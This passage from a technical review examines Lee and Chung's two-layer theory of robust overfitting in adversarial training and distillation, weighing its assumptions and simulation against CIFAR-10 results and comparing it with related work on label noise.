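5. **An attacker exploits the memorised noise.** On new images, a small change that resembles the memorised pattern can outweigh the response to u.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, memorising noise (the fourth stage) takes N(A/B)³ times as long as learning u (the first stage). Here A is the length of the signal patch, B is the typical length of a noise patch and N is the number of training images. The factor N appears because all the learnable images share u, while each noise patch occurs in only one image. With 200 images and patches of equal length, memorisation takes about 200 times as long.

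The model gives a reason why robust accuracy rises early in training and falls later. It does not reproduce the sudden decline after the learning rate is reduced, because its learning rate is constant.

#### The two theorems

Lee and Chung prove that, with high probability, the student learns u in every case. What happens afterwards depends on the data and the teacher.

| Training | Memorises noise | Robust test error |
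|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, only learnable images | No | Close to 0 |
| Plain adversarial training, a few unlearnable images | Yes | At least about ½ |
| Distillation from the good teacher | No | Close to 0 |
| Distillation from the bad teacher | Yes | At least about ½ |

The first two rows come from their Theorem 4.7 and the last two from Theorem 4.8. The test error covers only new learnable images, so the unlearnable training images make the student worse at classifying images that it could otherwise classify robustly. In Lee and colleagues' model, this kind of damage occurs only through the bias term.

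With the bad teacher, distillation follows almost the same path as plain adversarial training. The guarantee for the good teacher holds only for a limited time, but that time ends after the other students have memorised noise.

Two earlier findings fit this account. Liu and colleagues saw no late decline when they trained on only the easiest images of CIFAR-10, which corresponds to the first row. In the other, a ResNet-18 lost robustness on some test images through robust overfitting but still classified nearly all of them correctly without an attack. The model predicts this too, because the noise in a new image rarely resembles the memorised noise unless an attacker makes it.

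### What the two-layer model builds in

#### Blindness to a feature

The student ignores v because Lee and Chung constrain its weights to make it do so. The theory therefore assumes the unlearnable set and does not explain why a ResNet-18 has more unlearnable images than a larger network. It also does not explain why the set grows with the budget, since the student in the model ignores v at every budget.

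Lee and Chung offer some visual evidence that real networks have such blind spots. They started from random pixels and adjusted them for 5,000 steps until a ResNet-18's second-to-last layer responded as it did to a given training image under attack. This produced recognisable objects for learnable images but noise or distorted shapes for unlearnable ones, which suggests that the network had extracted little meaningful information from the unlearnable images. The pictures are examples rather than a measurement, and they cannot show whether the network was unable to represent the features or had not learned them.

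#### Attacks on the signal patch only

In this model, the attacker can change only the signal patch during training but every patch at test time. Lee and Chung describe the restricted training attack as an idealised setting, and argue that if distillation fails even there, the cause must be the teacher's supervision.

But the restriction also makes memorisation possible. The theory requires ε to be larger than any value in the noise patches, so an attacker who could change those patches during training could set them all to zero. An unlearnable image would then contain nothing the student can detect, and the student could not fit it. Real PGD changes every pixel during training, yet a ResNet-18 still fits nearly all of its unlearnable images under attack. Real networks must therefore memorise in some way that survives the attack, which this model does not describe.

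#### The size of the predicted effect

With two classes, a robust error of ½ is no better than guessing, but robust accuracy falls much less in practice. With the low-entropy teacher in Lee and Chung's experiments, students lost an average of 7 points of robust accuracy after their best epoch, and the final networks were still far above chance. The theory also predicts a robust error close to 0 for the good teacher, but even with the high-entropy teacher, robust error on CIFAR-10 was about 45% under PGD.

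The theory also implies that removing some unlearnable images should not help if a few remain, because a few are enough to ruin robust accuracy. In real networks, however, the damage seems to accumulate gradually. On CIFAR-10, removing the hardest tenth of the training set reduced the late decline in robust accuracy by about a third, and robust accuracy fell further as Lee and Chung added more unlearnable images.

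#### Conditions far from real data

The proofs require d, the number of values in a patch, to be at least of the order of N², where N is the number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so N² is 2.5 billion, but a whole image contains only 3,072 values. The proofs also require the number of unlearnable images to be at most a fraction of the logarithm of d. ResNet-18 has 5,217 such images on CIFAR-10, while the logarithm of 3,072 is about 8.

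Such conditions often make a proof manageable, and Lee and Chung's simulation suggests that the same behaviour may occur well outside them. They trained the two-layer network on 200 artificial images, each with four patches of 100 numbers, and varied the share of unlearnable images. As that share rose, robust test accuracy stayed high with the good teacher but collapsed with the bad teacher and with plain adversarial training, even though robust training accuracy reached 100%.

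Lee and Chung present this simulation as a test under the exact conditions of the theory, but d was 100 and N² was 40,000, so those conditions did not hold. The simulation is better read as evidence that the mechanism does not depend on them. It still assumed that the student is blind to v, so it does not test that assumption.

### Feature learning and label noise

Lee and Chung build on two papers that Li and Li published in 2025, which also track how a network learns features from patches during training. According to Lee and Chung, the first explains how adversarial training learns robust features, and the second shows how memorisation creates a gap between robust accuracy on training and test data. The attack that changes only the signal patch comes from the second paper. Both papers cover adversarial training without a teacher. Lee and Chung add a teacher and trace the harmful memorisation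 to the images the student cannot learn.

An older line of work attributes adversarial vulnerability to wrong labels. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal et al., 2020) argued that a network can memorise wrong labels with little loss of clean accuracy and still become easier to attack. If a network memorises a picture of a dog labelled "cat", it classifies that picture, and usually a small region around it, as "cat". Few new pictures of dogs fall inside that region, so clean accuracy hardly changes, but an attacker can alter nearby pictures to move them into it. This is similar to Lee and Chung's last stage, in which memorised noise does little harm until an attacker exploits it.

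More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a more general result about noisy labels. It applies to networks that output a number between −1 and 1 and train with squared error. Let v be the average variance of the label for a given image, R the training loss on clean images, and L the network's Lipschitz constant. Then

test loss under attack − training loss under attack ≥ v − (√R + Lε)²

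An attack of Euclidean length ε can change the output by at most Lε, so the training loss under attack is at most (√R + Lε)². The test loss is at least v, even without an attack, because no network can predict random errors in new labels. Subtracting the training limit from the test limit gives the bound.

Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong at random, so the variance v is 0.19. If the network fits every training label exactly and Lε is 0.2, the gap is at least 0.15. If Lε is 0.5, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Without any attack the gap would be at least 0.19, so the bound does not explain why memorisation harms robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Explaining that requires an account of how attackers exploit what the network has memorised, such as those of Sanyal and colleagues or Lee and Chung.

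The result of More and colleagues also helps connect wrong labels with correctly labelled hard images. In Lee and Chung's model, the label of an unlearnable image is correct, but no information available to the student predicts it. For the student, the label is as random as a coin toss, with a variance of 1. If a tenth of all images are unlearnable, v is 0.1 for the student even though no label is wrong.
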